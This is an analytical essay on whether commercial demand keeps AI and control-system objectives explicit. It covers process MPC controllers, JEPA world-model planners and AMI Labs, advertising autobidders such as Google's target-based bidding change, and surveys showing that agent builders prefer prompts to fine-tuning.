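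Reuse only partly explains why these controllers keep an explicit cost. Plants change their targets often. A local optimizer usually sends the controller new ones every hour, and most products recalculate the steady-state targets at every step. But a precomputed controller can also accept a new setpoint, since the furnace's 0.4 works just as well for a target of 185 °C. The explicit cost is needed only when someone changes the weights, the limits or the list of working equipment.

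Reusing a controller at another plant poses a different problem, because every plant needs its own model. To build one, engineers typically move each valve 8 to 15 times and record what happens, in a test that can run day and night for 5 to 15 days. The vendor can reuse the optimizer and the form of the objective function, but entering a new customer's objective is a small part of the installation.

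Safety is hard to separate from constraint handling, because a limit on reactor temperature protects both the equipment and the profit. Qin and Badgwell rank preventing limit violations first among the aims of an MPC controller, ahead of reaching the most profitable operating point. Some products also shut themselves off when a critical measurement fails. On this evidence, constraint handling was the main reason plants kept an explicit objective, and flexibility between customers was a useful addition.

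### What the weights reveal

MPC is among the best cases for inspectable goals because the terms in its objective refer to measured quantities with familiar units. But engineers found that weights became hard to choose as controllers grew. With dozens of outputs, someone has to decide how many degrees of error in one reactor matter as much as a given flow error in another. Several vendors responded by letting plants rank their goals. HIECON, for example, first brings the outputs as close to target as it can, then uses any remaining freedom to improve the valve positions. A ranked list is easier to read than a table of weights, although it cannot express every trade-off.

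Some controllers also do not fully optimize their stated objective. One of the fastest products in the survey solves the problem without the valve limits, then cuts any adjustment that exceeds them back to the limit. This loses some performance, and Qin and Badgwell say the loss is difficult to predict. Engineers therefore spend much of their time testing controllers in simulation before connecting them to a plant. They can read the objective, but they still have to check how the controller behaves when the model is wrong or several limits apply at once.

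By 1999, a few vendors had put neural networks inside MPC. Aspen Target and Process Perfecter used them to predict how a plant with nonlinear behaviour would respond, but the objective and the limits were still written explicitly, outside the network. Aspen Target also estimated whether its network was working far from its training data and, if so, gradually reduced the network's contribution to zero.

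### Computing the answers in advance

The controller in a missile or a small motor may have only milliseconds to act, which may be too short to solve an optimization problem each time. In most of the linear products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed, computing time grew with the cube of the number of planned adjustments, so planning twice as many took eight times as long.

Explicit MPC avoids this by computing the control law offline. The word "explicit" refers to that law, not to the objective. For the furnace, with equal weights and a limit of 3 points a minute, the best move is 0.4 times the gap when the gap is within 7.5 degrees of zero. When the gap is larger, the best move is 3 points up or down, whichever narrows it. These three rules replace the optimizer. For linear models with quadratic costs and linear limits, engineers can always divide the plant's possible states into regions like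 these, each with its own simple formula. At run time the controller looks up the plant's current region and applies its formula.

The table can grow very quickly. Planning two valves over ten minutes involves 20 adjustments, which gives 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, combinations of limits. Most of them never occur in an optimal plan, but if 10,000 do, the table needs 10,000 regions. With four measured variables and eight boundaries per region, each region takes about 50 numbers. At 4 bytes per number, the table would take 2 megabytes, which is more memory than many small control chips have.

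A neural approximation takes less space. Engineers solve the optimization problem offline for many states and train a network to reproduce the answers. A network with four inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and two outputs has 1,282 parameters, or about 5 kilobytes. It runs in a fixed, very short time, but its answers are only approximate. Engineers can cap the size of valve moves, but this doesn't guarantee that the temperature will stay below its limit.

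Both forms can keep the setpoint as an input but lose the other explicit settings for the goal. When the furnace engineer raises s from 1 to 16, the multiplier falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and the boundaries move from 7.5 degrees to 30, so all three rules need recomputing. With a neural approximation, the engineer has to solve the training examples again and retrain the network. One could instead train the network on many values of s and supply s as a conditioning input, but the network might not follow it accurately. An operator reading the settings page of a precomputed controller would still see the target temperature, but might also see a weight that no longer has any effect.

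### LeCun's cost module

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta, wants to extend this style of control to machines that learn their model of the world from video and sensors. He left Meta in November 2025 and started AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) to pursue the idea.

His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent with several modules. A world model predicts the results of actions, an actor proposes the actions, and a cost module scores the predicted states. The score has two parts:

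C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s).

Designers fix the first part, the intrinsic cost, and training can't alter it. This cost could penalize damage to the robot, for instance. The second part, the trainable critic, is a network that learns to estimate the future intrinsic cost of a state. A configurator module can change the weights of the terms to suit the current task. The agent looks for the actions with the lowest predicted total cost, carries out the first ones and plans again, much as an MPC controller does.

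The objective in this design is separate from the world model, as the market argument requires, but only part of it is readable. Reading the intrinsic cost wouldn't reveal what the critic had learned to avoid. If the critic wrongly assigned a high cost to a state, the agent would avoid that state even though no designer specified that cost. In the paper's design, the agent can also train a fast policy to imitate its own planning, which lets it handle frequent tasks without planning each time.

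### Planning toward a photograph

Meta tested a simpler version on robot arms. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model that turns each camera image into a grid of learned features and predicts how the features will change when the arm moves. The planning version learned from less than 62 hours of robot video with no rewards or task labels. To give it a task, a user supplies a photograph of the desired result. The system then searches for the actions that minimize

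‖predicted features − features of the goal photograph‖₁,

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of numbers. It tries 800 possible actions, keeps the best, samples new ones near them, and repeats this ten times. The arm makes one move and the search starts again.

The comparison system, Octo, also takes a goal photograph, but it is a network trained to imitate demonstrations and does no search. It uses the photograph as a conditioning input, whereas V-JEPA 2 measures and minimizes its distance from the photograph. Each success rate below is an average over ten trials in each of two labs.

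| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These results favour planning, but the two systems also differed in design and training data, so the explicit objective may not explain the whole gap. The pick-and-place tasks needed human help. The experimenters supplied two intermediate photographs and had the system switch between goals on a fixed schedule of 4, 10 and 4 steps.

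Planning took 16 seconds per action on one graphics processor, so the 18 steps of a pick-and-place task need almost five minutes of computing. Cosmos, a video-generating model, took 4 minutes per action while trying a tenth as many candidates. Sixteen seconds would be acceptable in a refinery that adjusts its valves once a minute, but it is very slow for a robot arm.

A goal photograph is harder to inspect than a temperature setpoint. V-JEPA 2 compares 16 × 16 × 1,408 features, or about 360,000 numbers, and nobody has written down what each one means. A user can't tell from the photograph whether a misplaced cup counts for more than a change in the lighting. Errors in the world model can also put the objective's minimum in the wrong place. In one reaching test, the minimum was at a move about half as long as the correct one, so the system could have optimized perfectly and still fallen short.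 Performance also depended on the camera's position, which the researchers chose after trying several by hand.

### Faster planners

Later systems plan considerably faster, some because their search takes less computation and others because training replaces part of it. The model in *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) still searches for actions that minimize the distance to a goal image, but it has only 15 million parameters and plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained vision networks. The planner in *Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also searches, but it predicts the outcome of a whole action sequence at once instead of step by step. It succeeded in 96.5% of attempts on average across four benchmark tasks and was 2.41 times as fast as an alternative called INTACT.

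*WA-JEPA* (2026) goes further toward amortized optimization. It trains a network to propose one action sequence and refine it using predictions. On a block-pushing task, planning took 32 milliseconds, compared with 1,047 for LeWorldModel, which evaluated 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds. The user still supplies a goal, but turning it into an action relies largely on a learned procedure. *JEPA Policy* (2026) describes a robot controller, trained by imitation, that took about 20 milliseconds per decision, fast enough for a robot that needs a new action every 100 milliseconds. It succeeded in 66.9% of trials on five real-robot tasks, but these tasks differ from V-JEPA 2's, so the success rates are not comparable.

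Better models can also make a stated goal more useful. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models with up to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot. Their planner's goal is a single final photograph, even in tasks with several stages, and its success on a real arm rose with model size. Only the models with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after picking something up. In *Slot-JEPA* (2026), a model that represents a scene as separate objects succeeded in 86.1% of robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for a newer version of V-JEPA 2. Replacing only the V-JEPA model's predictor raised its success to 58.3%, so a good part of the improvement came from better prediction. A goal stated in terms of objects might also be easier to inspect than one spread over a grid of features, though the success rates don't measure this.

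All of this is research. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the performance of earlier planners of this type "promising yet still limited". A benchmark result also doesn't show that a customer would pay for such a planner.

### What AMI Labs sells

AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of $3.5 billion. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reported that the company had no product at the time and meant to concentrate on industrial users. IO+'s *Europe’s $1B AI bet* (2026) lists robotics, healthcare and industrial process control among AMI's target sectors. In process control, AMI would compete with vendors of model predictive control (MPC), whose customers already have explicit objectives.

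The chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, told investors and customers not to expect quick sales. In Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, he contrasts AMI with startups that release a product in three months and have revenue in six. The same article mentions an early partnership with Nabla, a digital health company. LeBrun co-founded Nabla, so the partnership is weak evidence of demand from independent buyers.

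AMI had still not announced a product by September 2026. In ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report, AMI's Michael Rabbat says the company is in a "research and building phase" and declines to discuss product plans. The article also mentions exploratory partnerships in manufacturing and biomedicine. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that even the partners and suppliers of world model companies sometimes don't know exactly what the companies are building, and suggests that the silence is meant to keep competitors away.

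None of these reports names a paying customer. AMI may have private contracts, but it has no publicly known sales to support the market argument. Its investors have backed planning with a learned world model, but no buyer is yet known to have chosen this approach over a cheaper trained specialist.

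## Advertising platforms that take each advertiser's objective as an input

Online advertising has the paying customers that AMI Labs still lacks. On Google, Meta and the large Chinese shopping and video platforms, an advertiser can state an objective, such as sales at an advertising cost of $20 each, and autobidding software then bids for ad space on its behalf. One system serves a very large number of advertisers, and any of them can change their objective by typing a new number. If commercial demand for reusable agents keeps goals explicit anywhere, it should do so here.

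Advertisers on search engines used to set a bid for each keyword and had to work out for themselves what a click was worth. *AiAds* (2019) calls such bids too indirect and describes a search advertising system in which advertisers set a target cost per sale instead.

### From a target to a bid

A platform holds an auction each time it has an ad space to fill, for example when somebody searches for flowers. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers at Google, describes the problem that bidding software solves for each advertiser. Given a target cost per acquisition (target CPA), the software tries to get as many sales as possible at an average cost no higher than the target. A target return on ad spend (target ROAS) works similarly but counts the revenue from each sale.

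For auction j, let v_j be the predicted chance of a sale if the advertiser wins, and p_j the price of winning. Let x_j be 1 if the advertiser wins and 0 if it doesn't. With a target CPA of T and a budget of B, the software tries to

maximize Σ x_j·v_j

subject to Σ x_j·p_j ≤ T·Σ x_j·v_j and Σ x_j·p_j ≤ B.

The first constraint keeps total spending below the target times the expected number of sales, and the second keeps it within the budget. Winning auction j adds v_j expected sales, changes the room left under the target by T·v_j − p_j dollars, and uses up p_j dollars of the budget. If an extra dollar of room under the target is worth α_T sales and an extra dollar of budget is worth α_B sales, winning is worthwhile when

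v_j + α_T(T·v_j − p_j) − α_B·p_j ≥ 0.

Solving for p_j gives the highest price worth paying. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the highest competing bid, that price is also the best bid:

b_j = v_j(1 + α_T·T)/(α_T + α_B).

The platform doesn't know future prices, so it estimates the two weights from past auctions and corrects them while the campaign runs. The formula is less reliable in auctions where winners pay what they bid, as they have on Google's ad exchange since 2019, because the best bid there is a more complicated function of v_j.

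Platforms can train the model that predicts v_j on data from many advertisers. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) describes the resulting division of labour, in which the platform predicts each ad space's relative value and the advertiser's target sets one factor that scales all the predictions. This resembles the factored design that Beren Millidge described, with a shared predictor and a separate objective.

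### Two florists with different targets

Suppose a florist in Boston and a florist in Denver sell the same bouquets, and each ad has a 5% chance of producing a sale. The Boston florist sets a target of $20 per sale, the Denver florist sets $40, and neither has a budget limit. Each faces 1,000 auctions in which the highest competing bid is spread evenly between $0 and $5.

A florist who bids b dollars wins every auction with a price below b and pays b/2 on average. It takes 20 ads to make a sale, so a sale costs 10b dollars. Boston can therefore bid $2. It wins 400 auctions, spends $400 and makes 20 sales at a cost of $20 each. Denver can bid $4, which wins 800 auctions and produces 40 sales for $1,600, or $40 each.

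A 5% chance of a sale multiplied by the $40 target is $2, but Denver's bid can be higher because the target applies to the average cost per sale, so cheap sales can offset expensive ones. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) treats the $2 figure, T·v_j, as the lowest sensible bid in a second-price auction. At a price of $4 per ad, a sale costs $80. A florist who reads "$40" on the settings page might not realize that the system will pay twice that for its last few sales.

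Changing a campaign's target is easier than changing what counts as a success, because the target T is a setting, while the predictions v_j come from training on a particular kind of event. In Search Engine Journal's *Google Says Target Changes Don't Reset Learning*, a Google product manager explains that a new target on an established campaign does not erase its history, because the system already has data on prices and can scale its bids in proportion. But a significant change to the conversion goal, for instance from newsletter sign-ups to purchases, puts a campaign into a "Learning" status for up to seven days, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Updates Smart Bidding Learning Documentation With New 7-Day Limit*.

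### Bidders trained on past campaigns

Chinese platforms have replaced parts of this machinery with networks trained on records of earlier campaigns. *AIGB* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes Alibaba's DiffBid, a diffusion model, which is the kind of network that many image generators use. DiffBid starts from random noise and removes it step by step until it has a plan for the day, showing for example how much budget should remain at each point. A second network then works out which weights in the bid formula would move the campaign from its current state to the next one in the plan.

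DiffBid takes its goal as a conditioning input. In training, each past campaign has a score between 0 and 1 for the total value it produced, and may also have a label for whether it stayed within its cost limit. At run time, the operator requests a score of 1 and a campaign that stayed within the limit. The network then produces a plan resembling past campaigns that fit this description, without comparing possible plans to find the best one. In a simulation, requesting a score of 0 instead of 1 reduced the value obtained by about 20%, so the requested score does affect the plan.

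Alibaba tested DiffBid on 2,068 live campaigns in the first week of February 2024, against a bidder trained by reinforcement learning. With the same budgets, DiffBid's campaigns sold goods worth 2.81% more and had a 3.36% higher return on investment.

The advertiser's target can be hard to find inside such systems. *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration* (2026) notes that diffusion bidders typically absorb cost limits into the score, so someone has already combined sales and overspending into one number before the network sees it. In a later Alibaba system, described by Mou, Lv and colleagues in *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025), the operator always asks for a score slightly above the best in the records. They warn that this can produce unreliable plans, because the network has seen no examples of that score. They therefore train a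 second network to predict a plan's score and adjust the planner until its plans score well, which is amortized optimization against a learned score.

The video platform Kuaishou tested a diffusion bidder for a week on about 14,700 campaigns a day. *Generative Auto-Bidding in Large-Scale Competitive Auctions via Diffusion Completer-Aligner* (2025) reports 2.0% more conversions than the previous learned bidder at similar spending, and a 1.85% improvement in the share of cost-capped campaigns that met their target. *PRO-Bid* (2026) reports a 6.18% improvement in meeting constraints over seven days on an unnamed shopping platform. In a 21-day test on AliExpress, the method in *Beyond Single-Episode Optimization* (2026) raised the share of campaigns that met their return-on-ad-spend target by 2.02 percentage points. The platforms ran these tests themselves, and advertisers can't do much with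 a two-point gain unless they know the starting share.

In all of these live systems, advertisers still enter a budget and can add a target. Platforms have kept these inputs because advertisers' targets differ and change often, which favours a reusable bidder under the earlier break-even formula. *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026) goes further by presenting a method that adapts a shared bidder to individual advertisers without training.

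A system that uses a learned model can also keep the advertiser's objective as an explicit input. In *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling* (2026), a network only predicts how spending and sales will respond to different bid levels. An ordinary control program takes the budget and target CPA as inputs. At each step, it computes the remaining budget and the slack under the target, then uses both to choose the next bid level. For example, if the Boston florist has made 10 sales and spent $170, its slack is $30. This design resembles a refinery's MPC controller, with a learned model and a written objective.

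### Automating the rest of the campaign

Meta and Google are now automating the decisions around the bid as well. According to *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026), advertisers using Meta's Advantage+ tools supply an objective, a budget, a country and a set of images and texts, and Meta's software chooses who sees which version, where and at what price. Marketing Brew's *How Meta's AI push is changing ad creation* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg eventually wants advertisers to enter only a credit card number and a business goal. Meta has reportedly said this could happen by the end of 2026, but the marketers Marketing Brew interviewed expect it to take much longer. Google automatically moved some search campaigns to its AI Max tools in September 2026, according to Under30CEO's *Google Ads AI Max Auto-Upgrade Hits Small Advertisers*. By default, AI Max matches those ads to a wider range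 of searches.

The goal field remains after this change too, and it matters more as other controls disappear. But advertisers also used those controls to express part of what they wanted. A florist that excluded its regular customers from a campaign wanted new ones. If that setting disappears and the florist states only a target CPA, the software may find the cheapest sales among people who would have bought flowers anyway. Search Engine Journal's *Your Google Ads Account Is Hitting Its Targets* lists this as one way a campaign can meet its target while the business doesn't grow.

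### The same target with a new meaning

In August 2026 Google changed how its bidder handled targets that advertisers had already entered. Google's *Smart Bidding Practitioner's Guide* had described the aim of target CPA bidding as getting as many conversions as possible while maintaining the target. Campaigns limited by their budgets often did better than their target, and many advertisers relied on the difference.

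Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* announced that from August 17, campaigns with target-based bidding would keep more consistently to their targets. In its example, a campaign with a target of $10 per conversion that had been getting conversions for $5 each would now get them for closer to $10 unless the advertiser lowered the target. On a budget of $100, that campaign would go from 20 conversions to about 10. Google finished introducing the change on August 27 (Schwartz, 2026, *Google's August 17 Target-Based Bidding Update Finished August 27*).

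Suppose the Denver florist still has a target of $40 but only $400 to spend on the 1,000 auctions.

| Denver's campaign | Bid | Auctions won | Spending | Sales | Cost per sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No budget limit | $4 | 800 | $1,600 | 40 | $40 |
| $400 budget, bidding for the most sales | $2 | 400 | $400 | 20 | $20 |
| $400 budget, bidding to the target | $4 | 200 | $400 | 10 | $40 |

The $2 bid solves the optimization problem given earlier because it produces the most sales while satisfying both constraints. A bidder that aims at $40 regardless of the budget has a different objective, but the florist would see the same "$40" on the settings page in both cases. Google warned advertisers and gave them a tool for changing their targets, but they had to learn about the new behaviour from the announcement.

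Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* explains that the company made the change because results that beat the target could be confusing and became unpredictable when an advertiser adjusted its budget. For example, if Denver raised its budget from $400 to $1,600, the cost per sale would climb from $20 to $40 under the bidder that maximizes sales, but would stay at $40 under the bidder that follows the target. Google also says that the change does not directly increase anyone's spending and does not alter the auction itself.

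Outside data suggest that the change worked as announced. *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures from Smarter Ecommerce (smec), which manages Google campaigns for retailers. The median budget-limited campaign in smec's data had been beating its ROAS target by about 20%, but within three weeks it roughly matched the target. *Google changed the rules on tCPA and tROAS*, from the marketing agency Amsive, reports that cost per acquisition in the agency's financial services accounts was about 30% higher than before. Both companies sell advertising services, and neither figure comes from a controlled experiment. In smec's data, the stated target described the bidder's behavior more accurately after the change, and advertisers who had left their targets below their actual returns got less for their money.

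The correction applies in one direction only. In *Google optimises its own revenue. Advertisers have to optimise theirs*, Rijo (2026) recounts a podcast in which Ginny Marvin, Google's liaison to advertisers, was asked about a campaign that had a $100 target but was paying $125. She said the change would not help it. Anicca Digital, a British agency, had also tried target ROAS bidding in Google's experiment tool, and none of the campaigns came close to their targets. That account comes from a case study by Optmyzr, which sells bid management software and so has an interest in the result.

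Advertisers can compare the target with the average result, but have much less information about how the bidder produced that result. *Incentive Mechanism Design for ROI-constrained Auto-bidding* (2020) calls the process "totally a black box" from the advertiser's side. After Google's change, a guide from Optmyzr listed several things the bidder might be doing differently, such as bidding higher, entering different auctions or spending at different times of day, and described which traces of each advertisers could look for in their accounts. With a readable objective, an advertiser would not need to infer from such traces whether its bids had gone up.

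### Whose objective the bidder serves

A platform that bids on behalf of advertisers also sells them the ad space. Aggarwal and colleagues show that the most a platform can earn from an advertiser is the advertiser's budget or its target times its sales, whichever is smaller. The platform collects this maximum whenever spending reaches either limit. Denver pays $400 whether it makes 20 sales or 10, so Google's statement about spending would be true in both cases. But when the bidder aims at the target, Denver gets 200 ad spaces instead of 400, and the platform can sell the other 200 to others.

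Such gains do not stand out in Google's overall results. Search Engine Journal's *Google's 10-Q Says CPCs Rose 4%* reports that the average cost per click on Google Search and related services rose 4% in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, the same rate as over the first nine months. The change took effect halfway through that quarter, and the average includes many campaigns it didn't affect, so the figure is only weak evidence that prices were unaffected.

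*PlatformBid* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Kuaishou, adds constraints for the platform's own goals to the usual budget and cost constraints in the bidding problem. One example requires total platform revenue to be at least as high as under an existing bidding method. The simulated auctions also have a minimum price, to stop automated bidders from settling on low bids that would reduce the platform's revenue. An advertiser who entered a target into such a system would see its own constraint but not the platform's.

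Toni Poulain, an executive at the advertising agency Goodway Group, sees a principal-agent problem, meaning a conflict of interest between someone who delegates a task and whoever carries it out. Poulain points out in *Google's Bidding Change Proves Agentic Advertising Has An Agency Problem* that Google built the marketplace, the bidder and the system that measures the results. In this view, a target is a price the advertiser has agreed to pay, and the platform has little reason to beat it. Agencies benefit from distrust of automated bidding, but the conflict of interest is still real.

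Advertisers may have reasons to enter something other than their real objective. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) calls an auction incentive compatible if advertisers always do best by reporting their true target or budget. First-price auctions meet this condition when the software must bid by one uniform rule, even though that is not the best way to bid in them. In auctions that don't meet the condition, advertisers may enter a different number to get a better result, so the number would not reveal even what they want.

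Competition could in principle correct this, since an advertiser can hire an independent company to bid for it. But Google's *About Smart Bidding* says that Google's bidder uses some signals about people and their circumstances that only Google has. A comparison in Search Engine Land's *Going head to head with Google Smart Bidding* found that these signals benefit advertisers, although its testers complained that they could not see how Google's experiment tool made decisions. An advertiser who wants a bidder it can inspect may therefore have to accept worse predictions, which gives Google little commercial reason to explain how its own bidder works.

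## Language-model agents: prompts preferred to weight tuning

A company that builds an agent on a language model can write the agent's objective in ordinary sentences, whereas an advertiser on Google can use only the fields that Google provides. The company can put the objective in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every request, or train it into the model by weight tuning. Most of the builders that researchers have interviewed chose the prompt, which supports the economic half of the market argument. But their reasons had little to do with letting other people read the goal.

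### Fourteen of twenty teams

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked builders how they make their agents. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams whose agents served real users, 14 in full production and six in pilots. They also surveyed agent builders, and based their main results on the 86 of 306 responses that described systems in production or pilot use.

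"Measuring Agents in Production" reports in its abstract that 70% of production agents rely on prompting instead of weight tuning. That figure refers to 14 of the 20 teams interviewed, not to the survey respondents. Of the other six teams, five tuned models on supervised examples and one used models trained by reinforcement learning.

With only 20 teams, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 88% even if the researchers had drawn the teams at random. They instead started with contacts at large technology companies and widened the group from there. Most of the teams were in the Americas, and companies could decline to take part. Fifteen of the 20 teams worked at late-stage or mature companies, which can usually afford tuning more easily than small ones, so the share of untuned agents in the wider market could well be higher.

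The interviews are also getting old. The 2026 conference version of *Measuring Agents in Production* gives the same 70%, but from the same 20 teams, so it doesn't show whether builders still prefer prompts now that they have newer models and cheaper training.

Of the 53 survey respondents who reported how they wrote a deployed agent's prompt, 34% wrote it entirely by hand and 45% drafted it by hand with a language model's help. Only 9% used a program that automatically searches for a better prompt. So a person composed the instructions for most of these agents and could presumably explain them.

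### Why teams write prompts

The interviewed teams objected that tuning takes a lot of work and that a tuned model breaks when the provider upgrades the base model, so they have to pay to train it again. In the break-even formula, these are the cost of each training and the number of trainings a year. Two teams saw no need to tune because the untuned model already did what they needed.

OpenAI's *Deprecations*, which lists the models the company is retiring, shows roughly how often a customer has to retrain. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 in December 2026, 16 months after the date in the model's name. Counted the same way, GPT-4.1 will have lasted 21 months and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o 29 months when OpenAI retires them in January 2027. Some newer models have no shutdown date yet, so these figures don't establish that lifetimes are shrinking. But a customer with a tuned model has to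 expect to retrain every year or two even if its goal never changes, and sooner if it wants the newest model.

Many agents also have too few users to repay that work. Of the 35 survey respondents who reported their user numbers, 43% had only hundreds of users. An agent with 300 users who each ask it four questions on 250 working days would answer 300,000 questions a year. At the earlier example's saving of 8 cents a question, a tuned model would save $24,000 a year. That would cover one round of training at $20,000 but not another after an upgrade. Cheap adapters would remove only part of the $20,000, since much of it may be for engineers' time.

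Some teams had little interest in the saving. They told Pan and colleagues that the cost of running a model was negligible compared with the pay of the medical staff or senior engineers whose time it saved. These teams tested the most capable models available to them and chose the one that worked best. Seventeen of the 20 used closed models, whose weights they could not download.

Prompts can also cause trouble when a team upgrades its model, because instructions written for one model may work badly with the next. One team kept an old model running beside its replacement because the new one broke existing workflows. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected outputs) to rerun after an upgrade, so they relied on user feedback and on comparing versions in use. The advantage of a prompt is that somebody can repair it by editing text, often on the same day.

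Builders told the researchers that they preferred methods they could control and interpret, but they connected this preference with fast development. Of the 29 survey respondents who ranked the challenges they faced with deployed agents, 38% put technical performance first. One respondent (3%) put transparency and governance first, a category that included explainability. This kind of demand favours goals that builders can change quickly, and being able to read those goals is a by-product.

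### Teams that train anyway

Three teams tuned models only for enterprise clients that had enough training data and offered a large enough return on the cost. One of these teams supplies data-analysis agents to clients with very different computer systems. It built on general models but also made specialists for some clients. Under the market argument, such a seller would instead offer one shared agent and let each customer change the agent's goal. Varied demand can therefore lead to more specialists, particularly for large customers, who have the most data and can spread the cost of training over the most queries.

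Two other teams used tuned models in all their work because knowledge of a particular business improved the answers. One of these teams answers technical questions about software products. The team with models trained by reinforcement learning works in biomedical research, and three teams said they planned to adopt reinforcement learning later. Four of the five teams that used supervised tuning combined tuned models with untuned ones, so a tuned agent may still have a prompt that its builder can edit. The agent's behavior then depends on both the prompt and the tuned weights.

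Another case roughly fits the break-even formula. A team that migrates code between versions of Spark, a data-processing system, found a commercial model too expensive for its volume of work, so it tuned an open one. The team ran the model on graphics processors the company already owned, which avoided much of the hardware cost that a specialist model normally adds. Compilers and software tests can also check migrated code automatically, so the team can easily tell whether a newly tuned model works. An insurance team in the same study learned of its agent's mistakes only after financial losses or delayed approvals.

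### OpenAI closes self-serve tuning

Customers can tune a closed model only while its owner allows it. OpenAI launched a self-serve fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later extended it to newer models. A customer uploads examples, and OpenAI trains and hosts a private version of the model. OpenAI began closing the service in 2026.

| Date | What changes for customers |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that have never tuned a model can no longer start |
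| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that have not run a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train new ones |
| January 6, 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer train new ones |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shut down, along with every version tuned from them |

Existing tuned models keep running until OpenAI shuts down the base model. A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 on the last possible day will therefore have eight days to use the result. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown by asking its sales team.

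Customers had little warning. *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026) reproduces a reply from OpenAI's developer forum assuring a customer, about two weeks before the first restriction, that OpenAI was not removing fine-tuning. According to the same reply, the public documentation listed no GPT-5 model as available for tuning.

### Reasons for the closure

Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes OpenAI's email explaining the decision to developers. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. It added that prompting has become cheaper and faster, so it sees fewer uses that require tuning.

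In 2023, costs favoured tuning. When OpenAI opened its tuning service for GPT-3.5, CIO Dive reported that early users had cut their costs by shortening their prompts, without losing performance. Cheap general models have since weakened the case for tuning. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) lists GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI recommends as the replacement for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, at $0.10 per million input tokens. At that price, the 5,000-token prompt from the earlier distillation example costs the same without caching as it did there with caching, so the higher of the two break-even points applies.

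However, prices have not fallen for everyone. OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much per input token and two and a half times as much per output token. For a customer who would otherwise need that larger model, a small tuned model could still be cheaper.

The claim about better instruction following is consistent with the experience of the two interviewed teams that found untuned models good enough. It is most plausible for formats and tone, which OpenAI promoted as uses for tuning in 2023, and less convincing for other work. In a 2025 talk recorded by AI Engineer, an OpenAI speaker said some kinds of fine-tuning can do things that prompting cannot. In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who used a tuned GPT-4.1 to write fictional characters reported that a prompt combined with document retrieval did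 not keep a personality consistent.

Low demand is harder to judge, because OpenAI has not published recent figures on tuning. In April 2024 it wrote that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through the service, but that total includes experiments that nobody used afterwards. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, was meanwhile extending its own tuning service for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It said that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through tuned versions of these models, and it planned to keep tuned GPT-4o running until March 31, 2027. Microsoft was advertising its service, but the extension suggests that the service had paying customers.

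OpenAI's choices may also have reduced demand for fine-tuning. A customer in the thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* complained that OpenAI allowed supervised tuning only on GPT-4.1 variants and reinforcement learning only on o4-mini. By May 2026, developers could tune only models about a year old but could prompt GPT-5.5, so the fall in use doesn't measure how many customers would have tuned a current model.

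Some customers suspected that OpenAI wanted to save money or computing capacity. One, in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, guessed at cost savings, and another, in the longer thread, expected tuning to return once OpenAI had more graphics processors. Neither had inside information. The measurements of adapter serving described earlier suggest that hosting many tuned versions of one model need not cost much more than hosting a few. Keeping an old base model running just for its tuned versions could cost considerably more, because it occupies machines that a newer model could use. OpenAI's schedule is consistent with wanting to avoid that cost, since it stops the last training jobs just before it retires GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

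A harness is the program around a language model that supplies its prompts and tools and carries out its actions. According to the post *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026), the large AI companies increasingly train models to work with their own harnesses and on a few main uses, which makes the models less general. If so, OpenAI may have stopped tuning for customers while doing more specialized training of its own, and a developer who writes a prompt for an unusual harness would have to work against behavior that the AI company trained into the model.

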